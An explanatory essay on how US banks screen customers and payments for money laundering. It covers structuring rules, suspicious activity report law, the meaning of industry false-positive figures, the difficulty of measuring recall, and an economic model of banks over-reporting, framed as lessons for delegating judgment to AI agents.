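# What automated compliance screening in banking reveals about delegating judgment to AI agents

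## How banks screen customers and payments for crime

Anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance is the work banks do to meet their legal duties to know their customers, monitor their transactions and report suspected crime to the authorities. Money laundering means passing off the proceeds of crime as lawful income. A large bank processes far more payments than its staff could read, so software selects which ones people examine. Banks have worked this way for more than twenty years, so they have a long record of what happens when an institution delegates part of a judgment about people to a machine. Some banks are now trying to delegate more of that judgment to language model agents, which are systems in which a language model plans steps, calls tools such as databases and web search, and produces a decision or draft.

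The American rules date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*. At first the Act mainly required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In the 1990s the government added the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank files when it suspects crime. Banks send these reports to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that also enforces the Act. Staff did the early monitoring by hand, sampling transactions in branches or inspecting them in batches in back offices, according to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which draws on 63 interviews with specialists in compliance, technology, regulation and law enforcement. Congress tightened the duty to run an AML program after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and monitoring software spread even to smaller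 firms over the next two decades. Many of the first systems were credit risk and fraud models adapted in-house, but banks today are more likely to buy a standard product from a vendor.

### From a new account to an alert

When a woman opens a business account for a small grocery, the bank verifies her identity, asks who owns the shop and how it makes its money, and forms an expectation of how the account will be used. Banks call this customer due diligence. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which records a settlement with Bank of America, restates that a bank must understand the customer relationship well enough to develop a risk profile and must then keep monitoring the account against it. A shop that takes a lot of cash will usually be rated riskier than a salaried employee, and a higher rating brings closer monitoring. On November 17, the FDIC (2026), a federal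 bank regulator, announced that FinCEN had proposed new due diligence requirements, with the aim of letting banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

Once the account is open, the bank uses transaction monitoring software to search its activity for patterns that may indicate crime. In most banks, the payment systems send their data to this software in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the search happens after the money has moved. Redhead describes two main methods. One compares a customer's activity with what the bank knows about that customer, or with the activity of similar customers. The other, which is more common, applies rules. A rule is a fixed condition, and when activity meets it, the software produces an alert that calls for review. Most rules contain a threshold, which is the amount, count or score at which the alert appears. Banks often set different thresholds for different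 groups of customers.

Many rules concern cash, because of an older duty. A US bank must send the government a currency transaction report whenever someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. People who want to avoid that report split their cash into smaller sums, an offense known as structuring. The manual that federal examiners use when they inspect banks suggests ways to look for it. In the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the relevant part of that manual (the FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree on common standards), the sample filters include cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000, and smaller deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. A simple rule assembled from those figures would read:

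> Produce an alert when one customer's cash deposits of $7,000 to $10,000 each add up to $30,000 or more within 15 days.

Suppose the grocer takes in about $3,000 in cash a day. Her insurer will not cover more than $10,000 in the shop's safe, so she goes to the bank every third day. She deposits $9,100, $8,700, $9,400 and $8,900. The first three deposits total $27,200 and do not trigger the rule. The fourth brings the total to $36,100, and the rule produces an alert.

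A second grocer has $36,100 from a drug dealer. He knows about the $10,000 limit and deposits the money on the same four days and in the same four amounts as the first. The rule produces the same alert. Changing the threshold can't separate the two customers, because they are identical on everything the rule measures. A higher threshold would miss both, and a lower one would flag both sooner, along with many other shops.

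The $10,000 limit is under review. Senator Kennedy's office noted in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025) that Congress has not changed it for more than fifty years. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Giving weight to a long relationship would help the first grocer if she had banked there for twenty years, but it would also help a launderer who had kept an account for years or bought an old business.

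Banks also use sanctions screening software, which compares names in customer records and payments with lists of people and firms a bank may not deal with. It normally checks a payment before the money leaves. If the first grocer wires $6,200 to an olive oil exporter whose name resembles that of a listed company, the software holds the payment while an analyst compares addresses and registration numbers. Unlike a cash-deposit alert, this alert raises a question of identity, which documents can usually settle.

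### Review, investigation and decision

Redhead found three levels of investigators in the largest banks. The first level removes the obvious false alarms, the second looks for real grounds for concern, and the third investigates the remaining cases and advises on whether to report them. Investigators close most alerts without a report. Staff at the first two levels work mainly from the bank's own customer files and the internet, while the third level usually has a wider range of data and better analytical tools.

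The reviewer who opens the first grocer's alert sees cash deposits, which are normal for a grocery. Some reviewers would close the alert at that point, but this one notices that the account is only a few months old and sends the alert to an investigator. The investigator compares the deposits with the shop's card sales and with the takings of similar groceries, traces where the money goes next, and searches for earlier alerts and news reports.

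The investigator can also ask the grocer herself. Bank staff have had reason to be nervous about asking customers, since federal law forbids a bank to reveal that a SAR exists. But in September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the funds, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The grocer mentions her insurer and provides the policy. The investigator recommends closing the case, and the person or, at some banks, the committee with authority to decide agrees.

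Once assembled, the second grocer's file shows that he buys very little stock and that the cash leaves his account within a day for a company that has nothing to do with food. The investigator recommends a SAR, and the bank files one. FinCEN makes the report available to law enforcement, but nobody tells the grocer. His account may well stay open, because the bank's duty is to report, and it decides for itself whether to keep him as a customer.

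### The legal standard of suspicion

The test that separates the two cases appears in *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. A bank must file a SAR when a transaction, or several taken together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

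- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money or to evade a reporting requirement;
- the transaction is designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements, as structuring is;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

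The words "has reason to suspect" cover a bank that suspected nothing but held facts that should have made it suspicious.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. An alert alone does not start this period. The FFIEC manual gives the examples of an inheritance and a house sale, either of which can trigger an alert by putting an unusually large sum into an account that normally has little activity. The period begins only when the bank reviews the activity and judges it suspicious, and the review need only take a "reasonable period of time." The UK and the EU apply much the same test (knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion) but expect a prompt report where US law allows 30 days.

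Transaction data alone can't show whether a payment is suspicious, because the three grounds for suspicion depend on where the money came from, what somebody intended, and whether a reasonable explanation exists. A bank's records list the amount, date, branch and counterparty, but none of those three things. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the other regulators told banks that cash deposits at or near $10,000 are not enough, by themselves, to require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to think that the customer was trying to avoid the currency report. Structuring means arranging transactions for that purpose, and it is illegal even when the money was legally earned. A third grocer, with honest takings, would break the law if she kept her deposits under $10,000 because she dislikes government forms, even though her four deposits could be for exactly the same amounts as those of the other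 two grocers.

Software can measure whether activity is unusual. The international standards, written by an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force, separate unusual activity from suspicious activity a little awkwardly. They ask banks to monitor whether transactions are consistent with what they know of the customer and, in a separate recommendation, to report what they suspect. Redhead points out that this leaves banks unsure which they should look for. An inheritance is unusual but innocent, while a launderer who has run the same sums through a shop for years is ordinary by the standard of his own history. The FFIEC manual warns about this problem with the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large amounts of currency. Such a business should be withdrawing currency to pay the people whose checks it cashes, but a system that compares the account only with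 its own past would find nothing unusual.

Better data would partly close the gap. If the model included supplier payments and card sales, the second grocer would start to stand out, and a good statistical system might assign a fair probability to his being a launderer. But the model would still lack the first grocer's insurance policy, which is in a drawer in his shop. Nor would a probability settle whether the bank "suspects" a crime, because the law never states how probable the crime must be. Redhead found that an institution's attitude helps determine whether an investigator wants conclusive evidence or accepts a pattern consistent with crime.

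Regulators accept this looseness. The FFIEC manual calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment." It tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding. If the bank followed that process and chose not to file, examiners should not criticize the decision unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The bank also doesn't have to establish that a crime took place, which is law enforcement's job. A bank can therefore satisfy its examiners without anyone finding out whether its suspicions were correct.

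### What a bank can hand to software

The work on the grocers' accounts divides into five steps, and a bank can give any of them to a machine:

1. Choosing what to look at. The software picks the four deposits out of everything that passed through the bank in those two weeks.
2. Ranking. The software puts the alerts in order, so that staff reach the most worrying first.
3. Gathering evidence. The software assembles the file: the customer's profile, the account history, earlier alerts, news reports.
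4. Recommending. The software proposes closing the case or reporting it, with reasons, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. Deciding. The software closes the case or files the report, and no person reviews it first.

Banks long ago delegated choosing what to review to software, which is nearly all that rule-based monitoring does. Some later delegated ranking too, and by 2020 Redhead found banks using machine learning to sort alerts. In the process described above, people still do the last three steps, using software to store and find records.

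The five steps overlap. When the software chooses which cases to flag, it in effect also decides the cases it leaves out. If the second grocer had stopped at three deposits, there would have been no alert and no file, and the result for him would have been the same as if an investigator had studied his case and closed it. Ranking has the same effect on cases at the bottom of the queue if staff never reach them. Gathering evidence, though it looks clerical, can also change the outcome, because an investigator whose file lacks the insurance policy may well report the wrong grocer. A bank can therefore keep a person at the fifth step and still have delegated much of the judgment before the case reaches that person.

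In 2020 FinCEN estimated the burden of suspicious activity reporting, which it divided into six stages. *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden*, from Money Laundering News, lists the first three as maintaining a monitoring system, reviewing its alerts and turning some of them into cases. FinCEN left these three out of its estimate because it lacked the information to estimate their costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN's Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*.

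Deciding means either filing a SAR or closing the case without one, and filing leaves much more of a record. A bank that files sends the SAR to FinCEN and must keep a copy and the supporting evidence for five years. FinCEN and the other regulators confirmed in October 2025 that the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, and that if a bank chooses to, a short statement is usually enough. A bank that lets software close cases on its own is therefore delegating the decisions that outsiders are least able to check.

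## What the reported false-positive rates measure

Banks, vendors and consultants use the term "false-positive rate" for the fraction of alerts that investigators close without a report, and they commonly put it at 90 to 95%. This figure leaves out the customers whom the software never flagged, who are nearly all of them, so it doesn't show that the software misjudges nine customers out of ten.

### Three measures and a worked example

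Statisticians use "false-positive rate" for the fraction of innocent cases that a test flags. The industry's figure is a different quantity, and a better name for it is the false-alarm share. Neither one shows how many of the criminals the software finds, which is its recall. For a bank's accounts:

- false-alarm share = alerts closed without a report ÷ all alerts
- false-positive rate = innocent accounts flagged ÷ all innocent accounts
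- recall = criminal accounts flagged ÷ all criminal accounts

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, and customers use 1,000 of them to launder money. The software flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest, which produces 800 alerts on launderers and 19,980 on honest customers, or 20,780 in total. If investigators never make a mistake, they report the 800 and close the others. The false-alarm share is then 19,980 ÷ 20,780, or about 96%. The false-positive rate is still only 2%, because the software did not flag the other 98% of honest customers.

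Most of the gap between 2% and 96% comes from the rarity of the crime. The arithmetic is easier to see as a ratio:

> false alarms per true alert = (false-positive rate ÷ recall) × (honest accounts ÷ laundering accounts)

In the example this is (0.02 ÷ 0.80) × (999,000 ÷ 1,000), or 0.025 × 999, which is about 25. Only the first bracket depends on the software, which is forty times as likely to flag a launderer as it is to flag an honest customer. But honest customers outnumber launderers by 999 to one. Raising recall to 100% would still leave 95% of alerts false. With recall at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08% for half of the alerts to concern real launderers.

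The next table varies the example. In the second row, the software is the same but the crime is more common. In the last two rows, the crime still occurs in one account in a thousand but the software is different.

| Case | Recall | False-positive rate | Launderers flagged | False alarms | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 96% |
| Same software, one account in ten launders | 80% | 2% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
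| Quiet software | 8% | 0.2% | 80 | 1,998 | 96% |
| Narrow software | 10% | 0.05% | 100 | about 500 | 83% |

The quiet software has the same false-alarm share as the original but misses 920 launderers, compared with the original's 200. The narrow software misses 900 but has the lowest false-alarm share, which is the measure the industry uses, so a bank that chose on that measure alone would buy it.

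The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it surely differs between a small local savings bank and a private bank with clients in many countries.

### Where "90 to 95%" comes from

The familiar figure is old, and many of the people who repeat it took it from a consultancy. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of a company that sells detection software, credits it to the accounting and consulting firm PwC. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives "approximately 90%-95% on average" in its abstract, as footnoted background rather than a finding. The Swift-hosted study by Redhead gives a wider range, about 70 to 95%, taken from papers by the consultancies EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey. The PwC paper he cites dates from September 2010. It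 may also be Furst's source, and if so, a figure still in use describes the systems that banks were running sixteen years ago.

Furst's post also shows how the two measures get mixed up. In his example, a rule flags ten transactions between $9,500 and $9,999, one of which is suspicious, and he calls this "a 90% false positive rate." That figure is the false-alarm share. The false-positive rate among those ten transactions would be 100%, because the rule flagged all nine innocent ones. Across a whole bank, the rate would probably be tiny, since few payments fall in that $500 range.

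All four consultancies sell advice on monitoring systems, so they have some interest in making the problem look large, but other evidence also suggests that false-positive rates are high. For the *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), EY and ACAMS, a professional body for compliance specialists, asked compliance officers at large institutions what share of their alerts was "productive." The average answer among some 50 respondents was 24%, but more than half said 10% or less, and a few banks with rates above 50% pulled the average up. These figures were estimates, not counts. "Productive" meant only that an alert deserved investigation, whether or not the investigator ended up suspicious, so the share of alerts that led to a report must have been lower.

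Redhead's interviewees mostly estimated that 80 to 90% of alerts are false positives and 2 to 10% lead to a report, and they thought neither range had changed much in decades. Two of them had seen 20 to 30% of alerts lead to a report. The main ranges don't add up to 100% because Redhead counts an alert as a false positive only if investigators find it neither unusual nor suspicious. Some alerts are unusual enough to send back to the due diligence team but never lead to a report. If every alert that doesn't lead to a report is counted as a false alarm, the 2 to 10% range implies that 90 to 98% of alerts are false alarms.

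The largest actual count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for big American banks. Nineteen member banks, with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion, reported that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about four SARs for every hundred alerts. The group was arguing that the rules are outdated, but the figures come from the banks' own records, which makes them better evidence than impressions.

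Even so, four SARs per hundred alerts only approximates the share of alerts that led to a report, because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs start with a bank employee noticing something odd, without any alert. In the 2010 survey, respondents attributed about half of their meaningful investigations to monitoring systems and a third to staff referrals. If the 19 banks' SARs came from these sources in the same proportions, and each covered a single alert, about two alerts in a hundred led to a SAR.

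An industry average also hides large differences between kinds of banking. Redhead quotes conversion rates (the share of alerts that become reports) from a survey, EY (2018): 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate clients, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. The corresponding false-alarm shares run from 86% to 99.8%, so a bank can have an unusually high share simply because it does a lot of capital markets business. Capgemini (2023) also found that the ratio of SARs to alerts varied widely between banks. EY (2018) found no improvement in conversion since 2014, and EY (2024) concluded that effectiveness, "at least by its de facto measure, is not improving significantly."

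FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. It gives no count of the alerts behind them, so it can't be used to check the consultancies' range. "Over 90%" is probably a fair description of what investigators at large banks see, but there is much less evidence for the more precise "90 to 95%".

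### What a report or a closed alert proves

The worked example assumed that investigators never make a mistake. Real banks cannot check that assumption because they lack ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which cases were criminal. A senior investigator told Redhead that this problem is worse for laundering than for fraud, because a fraud victim telephones the bank, "but launderers don't leave a calling card."

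A SAR records only a suspicion, and a bank seldom hears afterwards whether the suspicion was right. The journal article *Are the old ways of transaction monitoring dead?* describes institutions that must defend their monitoring "without explicit, consistent confirmation" that their SARs are correct or valuable. The bank that reported the drug dealer's grocery may never learn that he was a drug dealer. If the cash had gone to a brother-in-law's building firm to repay an honest loan, the bank might never have learned that its suspicion was wrong.

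A closed alert is no more conclusive, because it means only that the investigator found a reasonable explanation or found no grounds for suspicion in the available records, which mostly come from one bank. Redhead points out that the signs of a crime may be scattered across several institutions and official databases. If the dealer had bought enough stock to look like a busy grocer, or spread his deposits over four banks, even a careful investigator could have closed the alert.

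Mistakes by investigators can even improve the industry's measure. If investigators reviewing the 20,780 alerts report only 500 of the 800 launderers, along with 700 honest customers, they close the other 19,580 alerts, and the false-alarm share falls from 96% to 94%. The system appears more accurate, although the investigators got 1,000 cases wrong and the bank reports only half of its launderers, when it could have reported 80%. Defensive reporting, in which a bank reports doubtful cases to protect itself, also lowers the false-alarm share. The errors carry over into any model that a bank trains on its past decisions.

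### How often police use the reports

Information from the police could fill part of this gap, but there is little of it, and much of the argument over false alarms depends on that scarcity. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that only about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Most of the rest stayed on file for possible later use. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study by the London think tank RUSI put immediate use at 1 to 2%. Redhead describes such figures as largely "guesstimates," because the agencies don't usually trace what happens to a report.

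American banks report similar numbers. Greg Baer, speaking for a bank trade group, told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 that the authorities follow up fewer than 10% of SARs "in any way" (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). The Bank Policy Institute then ran the survey that produced the figure people now quote most, 4%. That figure is a median and covers only banks that keep a record of inquiries from law enforcement. In a later explanation of SARs, the Institute omitted both qualifications and wrote that only about 4% of the 640,000 reports "resulted in any follow-up from law enforcement." The survey doesn't establish that, because a median across some of the banks can differ a good deal from the share of all their reports that led to follow-up.

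Inquiries to the bank are also a poor measure of use, because government agents can read a SAR in a federal database without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, including those that agencies ran through their own systems, and banks don't see any of them. But a search may turn up nothing of interest, so the number of searches doesn't measure how many reports were useful.

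Government agencies tend to start from their investigations and count how many involve a report, which makes the reports look far more valuable. The Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their investigators had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand a case. The IRS (2026) announced that its criminal investigators had searched the reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In nearly 80% of investigations, the main subject had a SAR. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a report of any kind, which suggests that investigators mostly use the data to build cases that started elsewhere.

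The banks' 4% is a share of reports and the tax investigators' 80% is a share of investigations, so both can be right. With millions of reports and far fewer investigations, almost every investigation could involve a SAR even if very few SARs ever reached an investigation. People mix up denominators in the same way when they confuse a 96% false-alarm share, which is measured against all alarms, with a 2% false-positive rate, which is measured against all legitimate activity.

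A rough calculation from FinCEN's review gives the banks some support. The review lists five FBI programs, including complex financial crime, public corruption and international terrorism, whose subjects appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or roughly 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed. This gives some idea of how many reports fall outside the FBI's active work in those programs at any one time. It doesn't measure how many reports are used, because it leaves out every other agency and a report may matter years after a bank files it. A subject's appearance in a SAR also doesn't show that the SAR helped.

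A 2021 law required the Justice Department to produce annual statistics on how agencies use the reports, including how often the reports contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted supplied the required figures. The department's first report consisted mainly of descriptions from 12 agencies of how they found the reports useful.

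Some of the reasons are practical. Officials said that one investigation might involve more than 100 reports, only some of them helpful, and that their case systems don't record which report each piece of evidence came from. Prosecutors rarely cite a SAR in court because the law keeps it confidential. Neither statute nor regulation defines "use," so it is unclear whether an agent who glances at a report has used it in the same sense as one who builds an indictment on it. The department's officials thought that connecting reports to outcomes would cost too much with their existing systems.

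FinCEN surveys people who search its database. About 1,400 answered in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who query the data found the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that it did not analyze how people who didn't reply might differ. Users also can't judge the millions of reports that never came up in their searches.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. The Egmont Group (2026), an association of the national agencies that receive these reports, lists poor or defensive reports and weak feedback among the recurring weaknesses of countries with less effective systems. Even perfect records of how police used the reports wouldn't show which reports were accurate. Police may ignore an accurate report about a small launderer because they have larger ones to pursue, or follow up a report and find that the customer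 did nothing wrong.

### Why recall is almost never measured

To calculate recall, a bank would need to know how many launderers its software failed to flag. It could estimate this by investigating a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample would have to be very large. In the worked example, 979,220 accounts have no alert, and 200 of them, or about one in 4,900, belong to launderers. An investigator who examined 1,000 unflagged accounts would most likely find no launderers. To find ten, the bank would have to investigate about 49,000 accounts, more than twice as many as the software flagged. The investigators would also have to recognize all ten from records that had not triggered an alert.

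Banks can narrow the search by sampling activity just under an alert threshold, a practice known as below-threshold testing. This takes less work than random sampling because crime is more likely just under a threshold. But the sample includes only activity that almost triggered an existing rule, so it will miss any laundering method that none of the bank's rules covers.

The IRS figure doesn't measure recall, the share of financial criminals that banks detect, even though nearly 80% of the people under investigation had a SAR. Investigators didn't choose their subjects independently of the reports. Some investigations began with a SAR, and banks may have filed other SARs only after agents started asking about the customer. The figure also includes SARs from any institution, so a launderer with accounts at five banks counts as detected even if only one of them filed a report. Above all, the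 figure leaves out criminals whom neither banks nor investigators have noticed, who matter most for measuring recall.

Effectiveness is similarly hard to measure for whole countries. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) assessed the current regime in several ways and concluded that it "seems far from effective", though they conceded that efficacy is hard to measure. Supervisors also give banks little reason to try to measure it. According to ACAMS's *Incentivizing Effectiveness* (2025), many compliance professionals think their main job should be to give the government highly useful information, but most say their evaluations rarely consider whether they do. One likely reason is that usefulness is subjective and hard to assess.

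### Whether a high false-alarm share means a bad system

When the crime is rare, software with a low false-positive rate and good recall will still produce mostly false alarms, as the base-rate arithmetic shows. A high false-alarm share therefore doesn't prove that a system is failing, though vendors often present it as proof. Sanctions screening is the extreme case. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million, when they screened payments and accounts, and some had found no true customer match. A bank that stopped screening because true matches are so rare would break the law the first time it processed a payment from a listed company.

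Most women called back after a screening mammogram do not have cancer. Doctors accept this because further tests can settle the question fairly quickly for most of them, while a missed tumor may kill. In the worked example, a bank reviews 26 alerts for each launderer it finds. Whether that is too many likewise depends on what a review costs and how much harm the launderer would otherwise do.

The comparison with medical screening helps the banks less than it seems to. A biopsy usually establishes whether a suspicious growth is cancer, but bank investigators have no test as conclusive. Doctors also learn about many of the cancers that screening missed, because those tumors tend to cause symptoms later, and they can compare deaths among people who were and weren't offered screening. Doctors can therefore defend false alarms with evidence about what screening catches, what it misses and how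 many lives it saves, but banks that cite medicine as a precedent haven't collected comparable evidence.

Some of the waste also appears avoidable. Redhead reports that Singapore's regulator found many institutions with no schedule for reviewing their software's settings, and a vendor specialist told him of mid-sized firms that had kept the "factory settings." When front-office staff raise an alert themselves, interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of cases lead to a report. That is perhaps ten times the software's rate, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because staff refer only cases that already seem odd to them, and nobody knows how many launderers they serve without suspicion. The narrow software in the table likewise combines a high conversion rate with unknown recall.

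Bankers seem fairly comfortable with these figures. In the 2010 survey, 75% of respondents were at least somewhat satisfied with their systems, although most of them rated no more than a tenth of their alerts productive. Capgemini found that the vast majority of the banks in its study called their process cost-efficient "despite very high false positives ratios." This might mean that banks value the launderers they catch. It might equally mean that they see the system's purpose as satisfying examiners, since about 70% of respondents in 2010 preferred vendors' products for their credibility with regulators.

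A single bank could evaluate its own screening much better than the published figures do. It could give a sample of closed alerts to a second team that doesn't know the first team's decisions, and see how often the two disagree. When a customer is later convicted, or a subpoena arrives, it could check whether the software had flagged the account and what the investigator did with the alert. Those cases are biased toward criminals who were caught, but they are the closest a bank has to known positives. It could also run a rival system on the same accounts, limit both systems to the same number of alerts, and have investigators review the alerts without knowing which system produced them. If the rival found twice as many cases that a second team also judged suspicious, the bank's current software would look bad whatever its share of false alarms.

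The assessment should also include costs. The 19 banks spent approximately $2.4 billion on Bank Secrecy Act compliance, or about $3,750 for each SAR they filed. This figure is crude because the money also paid for due diligence and millions of currency reports, and it leaves out the harm a false alarm does to the customer. The bank would have to compare it with the value of a SAR, which only the government can provide. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wants a bank's program to be judged partly on whether it gives the government highly useful information. In March 2025 IRS investigators started a partnership called CI-FIRST that promises banks "actionable feedback" on their reports. Unless that feedback also covers the reports nobody used, banks will hear mainly about the useful ones.

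## Why banks over-report, and what false alarms cost customers

Banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, although few seem to produce results. A bank risks a large fine if it misses a launderer, while needlessly reporting an honest customer takes between half an hour and three hours of an employee's time, according to a FinCEN estimate that the economist Előd Takáts cites. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) analyzed the consequences of this imbalance using the first formal model of money laundering enforcement.

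### The "crying wolf" model

The model covers a single transfer with a known chance of being laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. Monitoring gives it a high or low signal, usually high for laundering and low for a legal transfer. The bank then either files a report or stays silent. It cannot express how strong its suspicion is, and nobody can reconstruct the signal afterwards. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal transfer.

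A bank that has seen the signal therefore files a report when

> probability of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. Then 260 transfers have a high signal, and 80 of them (31%) are laundering. The other 740 have a low signal, and 20 of them (2.7%) are laundering. A report costs the bank $100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. For a low-signal transfer, the expected penalty for not reporting is 2.7% × 5% of the fine, which exceeds $100 when the fine is above $74,000. With a fine that large, the bank reports even low-signal transfers, which it considers 97% likely to be legal.

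The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, a bank that faces a fine of less than $9,000 saves money by not monitoring at all.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Laundering among reported transfers | Launderers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | n/a | about 19 |
| $50,000 | Reports high signals only | 260 | 31% | about 47 |
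| $100,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | about 19 |

The last column follows from Takáts's assumption that the government works hardest where laundering is most likely. With a $50,000 fine, it concentrates on the 260 reported transfers and uncovers 57% of the laundering among them. With a $100,000 fine, every transfer has a report, so the government can only spread its effort evenly, as it would with no reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve," after the curve in tax economics on which higher rates eventually bring in less revenue. Society is worse off in the last row than in the first because it also pays for the monitoring and for a thousand useless reports.

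The obvious remedy is lower fines. Takáts also suggests a fee for each report and a "safe harbor," a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. The fee would make a bank take into account that each extra report makes the others less useful, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. A more surprising result is that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder anyway, so a bank is more likely to be caught failing to report, and the pressure on it rises even if the fine stays the same. By this reasoning, raising fines under the Patriot Act after September 11 was an understandable mistake.

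Takáts also expected technology to make reports cheaper, which could itself lead banks to cry wolf. If software that drafts reports cut their cost from $100 to $10, the highest workable fine in the example would fall from $74,000 to $7,400. At $3 a report, no fine would work, because it would take about $2,700 to make the bank monitor, but anything above $2,220 would make it report everything. If monitoring costs fell in proportion, some fines would still work, but they would be much lower than before. A bank that automated its reports and faced the same penalties would therefore have more reason to file them indiscriminately.

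### Evidence for and against

Takáts compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions in which laundering was the most serious offense peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. In 2005, FinCEN complained about institutions filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." This fits the model, but it doesn't establish that fines caused the change. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and estimates of laundering are very rough.

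Paperwork may also have encouraged banks to over-report. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* notes that FinCEN's earlier guidance encouraged banks to document each decision not to file. Regulators clarified in October 2025 that no such record is necessary. This makes it a little easier not to file, which should have some of the effect of a reporting fee.

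The best test of whether pressure makes reports worse comes from Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on inspections in 2012 and 2013 to compare inspected banks with similar banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks later filed about 18% more reports. The effect came from inspections that led to formal action, such as a letter of reprimand or a proposed fine. The share of reports that the Italian agency receiving them rated as high-risk did not change significantly, so the extra reports seem to have been about as good as the old ones.

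This is evidence against the view that any added pressure makes reports worse. It is weaker evidence against the model, because the model predicts useful extra reports when fines are below the ceiling, as Italian penalties may have been.

Italian banks also rate the risk of their own reports, so they can tell the authorities how worried they are, which the model rules out. After an inspection, they filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, but the agency's own ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either thought they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look as if they were. If the second explanation is right, banks can inflate their risk ratings as well as the number of reports they file.

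In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied Italy between 2009 and 2012, just after it had told banks to rely more on their own assessment of risk and less on fixed criteria. They concluded that banks probably did start to cry wolf. They infer that banks required less evidence before reporting, so false reports rose and missed laundering fell. They had no data on missed laundering, so they deduced its fall from their theory. They also measured the evidence banks required only indirectly, using the number of reports relative to recorded crime, which would change in the same way if banks had become better at detection.

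Both Italian papers cite a 2009 comparison by Unger and van Waarden, who found that a similar reform improved the quality of reports in the Netherlands but only increased their number in the United States. Gara and colleagues link this difference to Dutch supervisors preferring to educate banks and American supervisors preferring harsh sanctions. The evidence that pressure produces more reports is fairly strong, but whether the reports get worse probably depends on how severe the pressure is and what form it takes.

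### What the bank may tell the customer

The model includes a bank and a government but no customer, so it leaves out the harm a false alarm does to the customer. A customer may never notice any harm from a needless report. Takáts mentions a well-publicized one about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader. The damage is greater when the bank also acts on its suspicion. If it holds the first grocer's payment for olive oil, her supplier may ship late. If it freezes her account, she can't pay her staff, and if it closes the account, she has to find another bank and explain what happened at the last one.

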